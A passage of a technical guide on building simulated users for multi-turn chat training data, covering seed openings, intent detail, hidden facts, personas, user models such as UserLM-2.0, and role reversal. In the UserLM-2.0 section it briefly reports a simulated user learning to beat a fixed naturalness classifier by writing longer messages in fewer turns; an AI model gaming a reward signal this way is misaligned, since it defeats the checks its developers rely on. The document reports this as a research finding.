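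The alternative is to copy a real first message from a log such as WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M and have the simulated user write the user turns after it. Suh and colleagues tried both methods, and the real openings produced a somewhat better assistant.

Raw logs need cleaning first because some people paste the same template over and over. Naous and colleagues found one template in 81,196 WildChat conversations. They checked the most common seven-word sequences by hand and removed the conversations that used templates, about 20% of the English ones. Suh and colleagues automated this by dropping every conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times. This removed 36% of nearly the same data and 76% of the later WildChat-4.8M. The automatic rule is quicker, but it can also drop conversations from unrelated people who open with a common phrase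 such as "can you help me write an email".

A real opening still needs a goal. *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) infers one from the conversation that the opening came from. It uses 413 conversations from the OpenAssistant collection and 1,002 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The system extracts each conversation's central topic or task and puts it into the prompts. An "inquirer" model then plays the user and a "responder" plays the chatbot, and both see the full history at every step. The simulated conversation is meant to stay on the subject, not to recreate the original, and runs for at most six or twelve messages.

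Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether each conversation seemed to have an AI in the human's place. With GPT-4o as the inquirer, more than 90% of the simulated six-message conversations from OpenAssistant passed, a slightly higher share than of the real ones, so this test is not much use as a measure of realism. When the judge saw each simulated conversation alongside a real one, it detected far more of the simulations. In the sample verdicts, it flagged user messages as too detailed and too neatly organised.

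A real first message does not make the later ones realistic. Many of the conversations also failed to complete their task within the limit. A topic probably isn't enough of a goal, because it defines what the inquirer talks about but not what answer would satisfy the inquirer.

### How much of the intent to write down

The same goal can appear in the prompt at three levels of detail. For the nurse who can't sleep after night shifts, they might look like this:

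| Level | Intent in the simulated user's prompt | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The conversation goes wherever the model's habits take it |
| High-level | Get help with daytime sleep after a move to night shifts | The subject holds, and the model chooses the details and the words |
| Complete | New to nights; room already dark; drilling next door at 10; refuses sleeping pills; wants something to try this week | The first message contains everything |

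Without an intent, a developer can't ask for ten thousand conversations about a particular topic, such as shift work and sleep. The simulated user also has no reason to decline if the assistant offers to talk about something else, such as healthy breakfasts.

A complete intent causes the opposite problem, because the easiest thing for the model to write is the whole request. The nurse would open by listing the dark room, the drilling and the pills in one paragraph, the assistant would answer all of it, and nothing would be left to discuss. Naous and colleagues describe such a simulator as parroting its intent "with little added value".

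They chose the high-level version. To produce it, they gave GPT-4o a whole WildChat conversation and three handwritten examples, and asked it to summarize the user's goal without specific details. In one example, a user asks for five beautiful sights in Algeria, and the summary mentions only recommendations of places to see there. The simulated user then has to decide how many places to ask for and what kind.

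Models copy even from these vague summaries. Naous and colleagues measured how many words the user's messages shared with the intent, leaving out common words such as "the". The overlap was 1.68% for real people, 7.68% for GPT-4o and 23.95% for Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small open model. (Low overlap is only a virtue if the user stays on the subject, since someone who wandered off to talk about football would score very well.)

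Some tasks need every detail. A word problem can't be solved without all the necessary numbers, and a developer who wants to check the answer needs a fixed problem. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split the complete request into pieces they call shards. In their example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The production rate, the target and the melting are each in a separate shard. The simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it.

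### Keeping facts from the assistant and releasing them

The assistant must not see the intent or the facts behind it. If it did, it might answer the nurse's first message with "Since you'd rather avoid sleeping pills, let's deal with the drilling." She hasn't mentioned sleeping pills or drilling, so training on that reply teaches a model to assert things about its users that the conversation doesn't support. The assistant would also have no need to ask questions, as was the case in CAMEL.

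Assistants already ask too few questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao et al., 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models it tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases.

The benchmark VagueBench starts from 4,930 real requests that were complete. Language models label the goals and details in each request, then remove them in two steps. For example, given "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications", the first step replaces "summarize" with "work on" but keeps the bullet points and the economic focus. The second step removes those too, leaving "Help me work on this article". The removed goals and details become hidden facts. The simulated user reveals a hidden fact only when the assistant's question matches it, and gives an uninformative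 answer to any other question.

This rule is good for testing whether an assistant asks questions, but it makes the user oddly passive. In the nurse's conversation, the assistant offered tips and asked nothing, so under this rule she would never have mentioned the drilling. Laban and colleagues' user has the reverse problem, since it volunteers a new shard at each turn whether or not the assistant asks. An assistant trained on that would learn that it can just wait for the facts. For training data, a mixed rule seems more sensible, where the user reveals a fact when the assistant asks about it or when a reply goes wrong for lack of it.

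The right rule also depends on the task. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses different ones for three kinds of work:

| Task | What only the simulated user has | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The reference answer | Whether a solution is right, and perhaps which step is wrong, but no hint of the answer |
| Coding | The full specification of how the program should behave | An answer to the question asked, but no code and no pasted specification |
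| Writing | The author's notes and the target length | The smallest fact that answers the question, but no dictated text |

An assistant will eventually ask about something the simulated user's instructions don't cover. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, one simulated user had instructions to get a reminder postponed. When the agent asked for more details, the model playing the user made up the reminder's content. *ToolSandbox* therefore adds a "knowledge boundary" to the prompt, listing what the user does and doesn't know. The prompt for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, which *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reprints, tells the user that if its instructions don't include an order number, it should say it doesn't remember or have it. The newer *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) also treats anything outside the scenario as unknown.

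Restricting the simulated user to facts in its prompt works in customer service, where an invented order number would match nothing in the database. In ordinary chat, the same rule would leave a simulated nurse unable to say whether she drinks coffee. A prompt for open-ended conversation needs to include more background facts and let the simulated user improvise minor details, as long as its answers stay consistent.

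### Personas from sampled attributes

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) assembles personas from lists. A program draws an age from 18 to 65, one of 76 occupations, one of 50 cities and one of 44 subjects to talk about. It adds one of 12 emotions at one of three strengths, and settings for politeness, assertiveness, expressiveness and willingness to share personal information. That allows about 31 billion combinations, many of them implausible, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension. One model therefore checks each combination, and the program draws again if the combination fails. Another model turns the surviving attributes into a short prose description.

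The plausibility check's prompt gives an 18-year-old asking about elderly care as an example of a combination to reject. But some 18-year-olds look after a grandparent, and an assistant should be able to help them. The check will remove unusual but realistic personas along with contradictory ones unless its instructions distinguish the two.

Another weakness of lists is that somebody has to decide how often each value occurs. If a program picks evenly among formal, neutral, casual and blunt, a quarter of its simulated users will write formally, however real users write. *AgentHabit* (2026) takes the proportions from data. It measures fluency, politeness, variety of vocabulary and type of feedback in real WildChat messages, then samples each persona's habits from those distributions. The prompt describes each habit as behaviour.

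For a training set, behaviour may matter more than biography. Suh and colleagues' personas contain no ages or jobs at all. One user is in a hurry and answers a clarifying question with "just guess", another drifts into side questions that the assistant can't answer, and another types carelessly. Any of these forces a different reply from the assistant, whereas moving the nurse from Leeds to Toronto changes very little. (The careless typist has to misspell about one word in five, which sounds like a lot even for someone coming off a night shift.)

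### PersonaForge's profiles

Lv and colleagues start with the request and work back to a person who might have made it, a method they call reverse deep construction. A model reads a real query from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, infers a plausible persona, writes a scenario in which that person would need the answer, and adds a set of background facts called connected memories.

The persona has four dimensions:

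- Occupation has 70 types, each with a note of how technical the work is and which subjects go with it.
- Personality uses the 16 Myers-Briggs types, such as the terse INTJ and the curious ENFP. Lv and colleagues make no claim that these types describe real people. They use them because language models respond to them reliably.
- Technical proficiency can be expert, intermediate or novice.
- Knowledge background covers 25 fields and records the person's skills, familiar topics and blind spots.

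Compatibility rules stop a "non-technical" user from holding a highly technical job. Together with the other coherence checks, they reject 12% of combinations.

Lv and colleagues also tried the forward direction, in which a program samples the persona first and a model then invents a query for it. In their finance example, this produced an estate agent with three unrelated memories: a spreadsheet template, some pharmaceutical shares and a client's down payment. The reverse method produced a finance manager working on the acquisition of an Irish company, and all three memories concerned that deal. A simulated user with the finance manager's profile has far more to reveal over a long conversation, because each answer can lead to another part of the same problem. Training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on reverse profiles raised its score by 4.1 points, while training it on forward profiles raised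 the score by 1.2, which is within the noise.

Working backward from a request can produce a scenario that no longer fits it. Two people and GPT-5.5 checked 200 profiles and found none that had drifted from the query's core need. The reviewers differed over secondary details, with one finding the need fully preserved in 95% of cases and another in 81%.

The finished prompt, which Lv and colleagues call a SOUL prompt, contains the person's identity and situation, a description of how their personality affects their behaviour, settings for style such as message length, and the person's memories. The memories keep the simulator from changing details, such as its budget, partway through the conversation. The prompt contains no sample messages, because Lv and colleagues found that samples made all the users sound the same.

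They tested the parts by removing them, generating new data and training Qwen3.5-27B on it. Scores are percentages on their own benchmark of 138 tasks.

| Training data | Task completion | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| Full profiles | 76.5 | 80.3 |
| Without connected memories | 73.0 | 78.9 |
| Without flaws and traits | 70.5 | 78.2 |

Lv and colleagues call connected memory the most important single component, but removing flaws and traits together caused a larger drop. Both can be true, since the last row removes two components. But the rows differ by only 0.7 points, and the 95% interval for the full profiles' gain over the original model runs from 1.9 to 6.4, so the table doesn't show which part matters more.

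A separate test of the simulator's behaviour, which used 40 personas under six conditions, gives stronger evidence for memory. Removing the memories significantly changed four of six measures. Removing the personality, flaws or style settings one at a time significantly changed at most one measure, while removing all three changed five, so they seem to compensate for one another. Without memories, follow-up messages shrank from 80% of the first message's length to 58%. Lv and colleagues interpret this as users revealing everything at the start. Shorter follow-ups are what one would expect in that case, but they are only indirect evidence of it.

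In a blind comparison, annotators judged PersonaForge's simulated users to be human 72% of the time, real users 75% of the time, and users based on forward profiles 62% of the time. Each condition had 16 transcripts, so the ten-point gap between PersonaForge and forward profiles amounts to fewer than two transcripts.

### From a seed query to a prompt

Suppose the nurse's opening message came from a log: "just moved to night shifts and cant sleep in the daytime, any tips?" A developer could turn it into a full specification in five steps.

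1. Check the seed. It contains nothing that identifies a person, it isn't a template, and the problem is big enough for several exchanges. Lv and colleagues drop 8% of their seeds for being too simple.
2. Infer the person. The message would suit a nurse, a baker or a security guard. A model that always picks the likeliest answer will fill the dataset with nurses, so it's better to ask for several candidates and choose one at random.
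3. Write a high-level intent, such as better daytime sleep while working nights.
4. Add private facts that all belong to one situation, with a rule for when they come out.
5. Describe the person's manner as behaviour, without sample messages.

The prompt might then read as follows.

```
BACKGROUND NOTES ON MARTA (facts only, not wording)

Person:      ward nurse, 34, lives alone
Goal:        adequate rest between night duties
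Enough when: there is one affordable measure to try this week

Private facts. Marta mentions one only if the last reply
asks about it or overlooks it.
  - Light:      bedroom fully blacked out
  - Noise:      construction, adjacent building, from 10:00
  - Medication: declines all sedatives; relative had a dependency
  - Routine:    home 07:45, in bed by 08:30

Anything not listed: a brief, ordinary answer that fits the
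notes and the conversation so far.

Manner: on a phone, tired. One or two short lines, little
punctuation. Skims long replies. Says so when advice is
something already tried.

TASK: write only the next message that Marta types.
```

The real opening goes into the conversation unchanged, and the model first receives this prompt when it writes the second user turn. If the assistant has recommended thick curtains, Marta can say that the room is already dark. She mentions the drilling next if the assistant asks what wakes her, or if its next suggestion wouldn't help with the noise.

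The notes are in the third person because a model can copy a description into its message. Luo and Laban's prose descriptions all begin with "You are", so copying one produces a second-person prompt, a user turn such as "You are a nurse who wants to sleep better." The assistant may then accept the description as its own role and start answering as the nurse. The term "second-person prompt" also covers a user turn that asks what an assistant would ask, such as "What would you like to know?"

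An instruction not to copy has limited effect. Suh and colleagues' prompt includes one, as does τ-bench's, but the GPT-4o simulator that Naous and colleagues tested had the same instruction and still shared over four times as many words with its intent as real people did. It is safer to write notes that would make poor messages. A tired person wouldn't type "Construction, adjacent building, from 10:00" to a chatbot, so the model has to use its own words, and any copying is easy to spot. The stiff wording could also affect Marta's style, which is partly why the notes on manner are so specific.

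None of these projects has compared third-person notes with a "You are" description, so the advantage is a reasonable guess. A developer can test it in an afternoon by generating a few hundred conversations with each version and counting the phrases the user's messages share with the prompt.

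## Choosing what writes the user's turns

Once Marta's notes are finished, a developer has to choose what will write her messages. The five methods below differ in price, in how much the developer can steer the conversation, and in how easily the user starts acting like a second assistant.

| Method | Cost | Control | Risk of role reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes the whole dialogue in a single call | Lowest | Good over the plot, but the assistant's side knows the intent | Probably low |
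| Prompted user | A call for every user turn, often to a large model | Good | High without precautions |
| Instruction-tuned model continues after the template's user marker | Low, but needs open weights | Poor | Unclear |
| Trained user model | Low once someone has trained it | Depends on the training | Low in one test, but some models write both parties' lines in one message |
| User turns written independently of the replies | Low | Subject only | Very low |

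### The whole dialogue in one call

Generating the whole conversation in a single call uses fewer input tokens because the model processes its prompt only once. When two models alternate, every call includes the history again. For ten messages of 100 tokens each, the models process 4,500 tokens of history, plus a prompt for each call, to produce the same 1,000 tokens of dialogue.

Ding and colleagues' two example dialogues about coffee suggest a drawback of generating the whole conversation in a single call. In the single-call version, the user only picks up the words "in moderation" from the first answer, while the user in the alternating version raises a new topic, the jitters. A model that writes both sides can choose a question because it already has a convenient answer.

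The assistant's replies may also be worse when a single call writes both roles. Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot*, had GPT-4o write 20,000 single questions and answer each one in a separate call. When they asked for the question and answer together, the answers were shorter and less helpful. They still generated each of their 2,000 longer conversations in one call. The replies are the part the assistant learns from, and in these conversations they probably have the same weakness.

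Luo and Laban give a mathematical argument for separate calls. Let a configuration $\lambda$ consist of a model, its sampling settings and a prompt. A single-call dialogue uses one configuration throughout, while separate calls can use $\lambda_A$ for one party and $\lambda_B$ for the other. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{one}}$ and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{multi}}$ be the sets of probability distributions over whole dialogues that the two methods can produce with the same model. Then

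$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{one}} \subseteq \mathcal{F}_{\text{multi}}.$$

The proof takes any single-call configuration $\lambda^*$ and sets $\lambda_A = \lambda_B = \lambda^*$. Every message then has the same distribution as before, so the whole dialogue does too.

The proposition shows that separate calls can produce everything a single call can. Luo and Laban acknowledge that it doesn't show the resulting dialogues are better. They also write that the separate-call method "strictly contains" the single-call one, but their proof doesn't rule out that the two are equal. A small example shows that they aren't. With separate calls, one party can always write the most probable token while the other samples at random. A single call can't do this because it has only one temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At zero, both parties are deterministic, and at any higher value neither is.

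The proof leaves out a more useful point for training data, which is that separate calls can have different prompts. It imitates a single call by giving both parties the same prompt, so the assistant would see Marta's notes. With different prompts, the assistant can't know about the drilling until she mentions it, which makes separate calls worth paying for. In a single call, the model can only be told to write the assistant's turns as if the assistant didn't know.

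### Prompting an assistant model

Most developers prompt an assistant model to play the user. This requires no training, and the developer can change the user's goal, facts or manner by editing the prompt.

Better prompts help. *SimulatorArena* compared GPT-4o's simulated users with real people who had worked with AI assistants on maths problems and documents. It measured how well ratings of assistants from simulated conversations correlated with those people's ratings. With a plain prompt that asked for reasoning before each message, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences and writing habits raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. Simulation with these profiles cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

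In the maths task, the biggest gain came from describing how the person interacts, including message length, requests for clarification and style of feedback. One setting gave a length range. For example, when a person's messages ran from 3 to 43 words, the simulated user was limited to between 1 and 45. However, GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same real conversation that the simulation tried to match. A developer who invents a profile such as Marta's from one opening line shouldn't expect the same improvement.

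Role reversal is the main danger. Luo and Laban's annotators found it in 9% to 82% of conversations with an ordinary history layout, depending on the pair of models.

### Continuing after the user's marker

Software normally puts the user's message after the template's user marker, but a developer who runs an open-weight model can end the prompt at the marker and let the model write the message. *Magpie* (2024) collects requests this way, then has the same model answer them in the usual way.

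Models trained on no more than 400,000 *Magpie* examples outperformed official versions trained on more than 10 million. But they may do worse on reasoning tasks, which *Magpie* attributes to the small share of reasoning requests in the data. With an empty prompt, the model's own output determines what the user turns are about, and few of them required hard reasoning.

The same method can continue a conversation, since a program can add another user marker after each reply. Steering the simulated user is harder, because the natural place for Marta's notes is the system message, which the model has learned to treat as instructions for the assistant. Commercial chat services also usually add the assistant's marker themselves, so the method can't be used with those that do.

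The marker at least indicates whose message comes next. But if the model's developers masked user turns during fine-tuning, that stage didn't train the model to write them, and its ability to do so comes from pre-training or other unmasked text. How often it slips into the assistant's role is unknown.

### User turns that never see a reply

*TurnWise* avoids the problem because GPT-4.1 writes its paraphrases and related questions from the seed request alone. A program then puts these before the seed to make a conversation with two to eight user turns. The seed goes last so that any better and worse answers already collected for it can still be used in preference training.

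From Marta's opening line, this method might produce "What's a good bedtime after a night shift?" and "Do blackout curtains work?" It could never have her say that her room is already dark, because that is a response to advice. An assistant trained this way learns to handle a series of related requests but gets little practice with corrections.

*TurnWise* tested the data on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The paper's benchmark compares a model's answer at the end of a conversation with the same model's answer to the same request sent alone. A score below 50% means the conversation made the answer worse.

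| Fine-tuning data added | Benchmark score | Instruction following (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| 10,000 *TurnWise* conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| 10,000 conversations, part *TurnWise* and part self-talk | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |

In self-talk, a model sees the assistant's replies when it writes the user's turns. *TurnWise* concludes that its independent turns are the stronger data, but it reports no run with self-talk alone. The benchmark also consists of self-contained, related requests, just like the *TurnWise* training conversations, so a test in which users object to bad advice might give a different result.

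The losses in instruction following and knowledge are a reason for caution. Adding 10,000 *TurnWise* conversations to preference training instead raised the benchmark score from 35.0 to 41.2 and changed the instruction-following and knowledge scores by about a point or less.

### Training a model on real users' messages

Supervised fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the assistant's turns. Naous and colleagues turned this around and trained UserLM to write the user's turns in WildChat. In the notation used earlier, a conversation with intent $z$ and $K$ exchanges gives $K+1$ training samples:

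$$(z, h_t) \rightarrow u_t \quad \text{for } t = 1, \ldots, K, \qquad (z, h_{K+1}) \rightarrow \text{end token}.$$

The nurse's two exchanges would give three samples. The model learns to write the opening complaint from the intent alone, and to write about the drilling from the intent and the first exchange. Given the intent and all four messages, it learns to produce a special token that ends the conversation. A person in WildChat might have stopped there because they were satisfied, gave up or had to leave, so the model learns when people stop without learning their reasons.

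Naous and colleagues split the data by user, so nobody's messages appeared in both the training and test sets. The 343,951 training conversations produced 1,047,930 samples, about three per conversation, which implies that the conversations averaged only two exchanges. Training the eight-billion-parameter version, UserLM-8b, took 227 hours on four NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards. The weights are public, so other developers can use the model without repeating the training.

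The first check was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For $N$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{1/N}.$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The table gives perplexity on real users' messages, without and with the intent. PRISM is a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. USP, from another research group, was trained on 94,874 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

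| Model | WildChat, without / with intent | PRISM, without / with intent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Base | 98.3 / 48.1 | 90.0 / 40.9 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 26.2 / 21.4 | 40.3 / 36.3 |
| USP-8b | 32.1 / 21.8 | 50.9 / 30.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.6 / 4.3 | 14.9 / 7.4 |

UserLM has an advantage on WildChat because it was trained on WildChat data, but it also clearly outperforms the other models on PRISM. The instruction-tuned Llama predicts users better than its base model does, which is mildly encouraging for generating user turns by having an instruction-tuned model continue after the user's marker.

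As a starting point for training, however, the base model worked better. User models trained from instruction-tuned checkpoints had perplexities of 18.5 at one billion parameters and 27.3 at eight billion, so the larger checkpoint was the worse start. Their text also sounded less human. For the larger model, an AI detector's average confidence in human authorship was 56.5%, compared with 80.2% when training started from the base model. Role adherence was only slightly higher from the instruction-tuned start (95.5% against 94.0%). Assistant training seems to mainly affect how the trained user model writes.

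A model can predict users' messages well and still generate unusable ones. For task simulations, Naous and colleagues had to filter UserLM-8b's output. They blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as first words, disabled the end token, and discarded verbatim copies of the intent or an earlier message. They also rejected messages under three words or over 25, as longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once.

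### Six tests of a simulated user

Naous and colleagues then tested the simulators' behaviour. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better for every measure except overlap with the intent.

| Test | How it works | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | USP-8b | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of openings | Compares the words in 2,000 opening messages | 94.0 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
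| Overlap with the intent | Counts words that the user's messages share with the intent | 1.7 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Ending | Checks whether the model stops where a real PRISM user stopped (F1 score) | – | 1.4 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 63.5 |
| Naturalness | Asks the detector Pangram how likely it is that a person wrote the opening | 90.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Role adherence | The assistant asks the user to answer the user's own question | – | 38.9 | 80.2 | 98.1 | 94.0 |
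| Intent adherence | The assistant suggests a different subject | – | 71.0 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 94.7 |

The role test begins with a multiple-choice question from the user, such as what nickname Beauty gave the monster, with "beast", "ugly", "ugliness" and "satellite" as the options. The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulated user fails if its next message names one or two of the options. Naming all the options doesn't count as a failure, because that usually just repeats the question. Each model was tested on 2,000 of these situations, and GPT-4o answered the question in about six out of ten.

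This is a clever test, but it catches only one kind of role reversal. A simulated user that changes the subject or writes nonsense still passes. A real person might also type "beast?", and there is no human score for comparison.

In the intent adherence test, the simulated user asks a factual question, such as who sang "I'm a Nut". The assistant can't answer and suggests exploring unusual instruments instead. GPT-4o then judges whether the user sticks to the original question. Some real people would accept the change of topic, so a perfect score isn't necessarily the most realistic.

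### Whether a better assistant makes a worse user

Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants are worse at simulating users. On the role test, GPT-4o scored less than half as well as GPT-4o mini, which strongly supports this conclusion for that pair. The other results are more mixed than their summary suggests. They count GPT-4o ahead on two of the six tests, but by their own figures it leads on three: opening variety, overlap and naturalness, where it scored only 3.3%. Llama3-8b-Instruct also leads the related one-billion-parameter model on three tests, two of them by less than a tenth of a point.

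This evidence comes from two pairs of models, all from 2024 and all given the same prompt. It shows that a developer can't assume the strongest assistant will play the user best, but it doesn't establish that skill as an assistant makes a model worse in that role.

Newer models have similarly mixed results. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models from July 2026. Both almost entirely avoided crude faults such as copying the intent or switching roles within a message, but they rarely passed as human. The more expensive GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 10.2% of conversations, compared with 4.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna, though Sol conveyed less of what the user wanted.

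### UserLM-2.0

Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 to address the complaint that trained user models sound right but drift off topic before stating what the user needs. Training begins with the same kind of fine-tuning as UserLM, on a larger version of WildChat. The team kept only conversations with at least two user turns and, unlike Naous and colleagues, started from an instruction-tuned Llama model.

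They then used reinforcement learning. The simulated user talks to an assistant and receives a reward for the whole conversation:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \cdot (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

- Quality is 1 if the user avoids copying the intent, repeating itself and switching to the assistant's role partway through a message. Otherwise it is 0 and cancels the rest.
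- Coverage is the share of the user's sub-goals that the messages convey. An LLM judge checks this against a more detailed description than the simulated user receives, so that copying the vague intent earns little.
- Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier, trained to tell real users from simulated ones, thinks the user is more likely to be real.
- Termination adds 0.2 for ending after all the sub-goals are out and subtracts 0.2 for ending too early.

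The classifier needs regular retraining. The simulated user learned within 75 steps to beat a fixed classifier by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so Gul and colleagues retrained the classifier every 25 steps on new conversations.

For the final comparison, they counted a conversation as valid if it passed the quality check, ended on its own, covered at least 80% of the sub-goals and fooled at least one of three detectors. The table gives percentages over 2,000 intents, with four conversations per intent. SFTUser-14B is Suh and colleagues' trained user model, and UserLM-2.0-SFT is UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning.

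| Simulated user | Quality | Coverage | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 99.3 | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | 98.6 | 85.8 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 59.2 | 76.9 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| USP | 46.1 | 63.2 | 43.7 | 5.0 |
| UserLM-8B | 47.6 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B | 55.5 | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 75.9 | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
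| UserLM-2.0 | 89.8 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 87.9 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

USP and UserLM-8B have low quality scores despite their excellent role adherence in the earlier test, but the two tests measure different faults. A model may refuse to answer its own quiz question and still run past the end of its message into an invented assistant reply. The quality score also covers two kinds of copying, so the share of the low scores due to role switching is unknown.

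Reinforcement learning improved UserLM-2.0 mainly by keeping it on task. Its coverage rose by 12 points, and the share of conversations it ended by itself rose from 62.5% to 82.8%. Its naturalness is harder to judge. The average human-written score Pangram gave its text rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, but the average real-user score from a detector trained specifically on each simulator's output fell from 25.3% to 9.4%. Fooling one detector is enough to count as natural, so the naturalness measure doesn't show this decline.

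A poorly chosen naturalness reward can also lower the share of valid conversations. Without a naturalness reward, 20.7% of conversations were valid, compared with 7.8% when the reward came from a fixed classifier and at most 10.5% when it came from an LLM judge.

### Whether realism costs control

Fine-tuning made UserLM-2.0-SFT far more natural than prompted Llama-3.1-8B, which started from the same model, and barely reduced its coverage. The fine-tuned model covers 76.0% and the prompted one 76.9%, and the two stay close as the tasks get harder. With seven sub-goals, both cover 59%. Comparing UserLM-8B with GPT-5.6-Luna suggests that a developer must choose between a realistic user and an obedient one, but that comparison is less fair because the two models differ in much more than whether they were trained on users' messages.

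The older trained models leave out much of the user's intent on complicated tasks. UserLM-8B covers 88% of the intent when there is one sub-goal and 47% when there are seven. UserLM-2.0 falls from 99% to 79% and remains slightly ahead of the best prompted model, though only 13% of its conversations with seven sub-goals are valid.

To control individual messages, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, told simulated users what their next turn should do, such as supply information, correct the assistant or accept an answer. They then had a language model check whether the turn followed the instruction. They also measured how often turns written without the instruction matched it by chance.

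| Simulated user | Matched without the instruction | Matched with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 51.2% | 77.3% | 26.2 points |
| LLaMA-3-8B Base, prompted | 40.3% | 56.2% | 15.9 points |
| UserLM | 36.7% | 44.9% | 8.3 points |
| USP | 56.3% | 62.3% | 6.0 points |

USP and UserLM both started from the same base model, and both respond less to the instruction than that model does. This looks like a loss of control, but it can be repaired. Wang and colleagues trained another copy of the base model on user turns labelled with such instructions, and it complied 82.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 86.6%. The same model labelled the training data and checked compliance, which probably inflates the result, but the gap over the others is large.

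Trained user models therefore seem to follow the kinds of direction that appeared in their training. UserLM was trained on vague intents, which gave it few examples of following precise ones. In Naous and colleagues' maths and coding simulations, it conveyed 76.7% of the required information, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, and it added demands in 43.8% of conversations, such as that a function be called "rabbit". The assistant's score fell from 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user to 57.4% with UserLM. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to the more realistic user, but missing facts and invented demands could explain part of it.

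### Choosing by purpose and budget

Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0, $20.89 with GPT-5.6-Luna and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol. Their test of validity heavily penalises prompted users for sounding like AI, which may not matter for every dataset. If every conversation counts, the user's turns for a million conversations would cost roughly $500, $7,000 and $137,000 respectively, and the assistant's replies would cost extra.

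| Purpose | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out topics and formats | Whole dialogues in one call | The same; spend the money later |
| Collecting varied opening requests | Continue an open model after the user's marker | Add cleaned openings from real logs |
| Practice with a series of related requests | Independent turns, as in *TurnWise* | The same, with a strong model writing the replies |
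| Tasks where the user must reveal many exact facts | A cheap prompted user, with a check that the facts came out | A strong prompted user, or UserLM-2.0 with the same check |
| Ordinary chat with realistic users | UserLM-2.0, discarding faulty conversations | A user model trained on the developer's own logs, where users have consented |
| Corrections or refusals at chosen moments | A prompted user with an instruction for each turn | A user model trained on such instructions |

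## Keeping the simulated user from acting as the assistant

A prompted user is easy to direct, but it is also the simulated user most likely to start acting like a second assistant. For example, the model playing Marta, the nurse from the earlier prompt, may recommend blackout curtains to the assistant when it should object that her bedroom is already dark. Developers have tried to prevent this with prompt rules, reminders, and different layouts of the conversation history. Some researchers have also adjusted the model's internal activity while it writes.

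### Three proposed causes

Luo and Laban offer three explanations for role reversal, all of them as hypotheses.

The most obvious reason a simulated user acts like the assistant is that assistant training gives a model little practice in being the person who needs help. Each assistant reply also adds another example of assistant behavior to the context of the model playing Marta.

Role labels can also contradict the speaker's viewpoint. Chat software prompts a model to write the next assistant turn, whatever role the model is playing. Suppose a program stores Marta's messages as "user" and the replies as "assistant", then sends that same transcript to both models. The model playing Marta receives her complaint as a user's message and the advice about curtains as its own previous reply, so more advice is a reasonable thing for it to write next.

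The two models also copy each other. Each model's output becomes part of the other's context, so if Marta, the simulated user, gives one stray tip, she is more likely to give another.

Only the label explanation has been tested in a direct experiment. Luo and Laban changed the layout of the history and held everything else constant. The evidence that assistant training causes role reversals is circumstantial. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents playing customers slip into the seller's role more often than the reverse, which fits this explanation because chat models get far more practice at serving customers than at being them. But the study used 22 customer settings and only three sellers, and the team chose those sellers partly because they rarely slipped, so the comparison favours the sellers. The user models that Naous and colleagues trained on real messages also stayed in role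 on their quiz test much more often than GPT-4o did. Neither study varied the assistant training of a single base model and counted the reversals.

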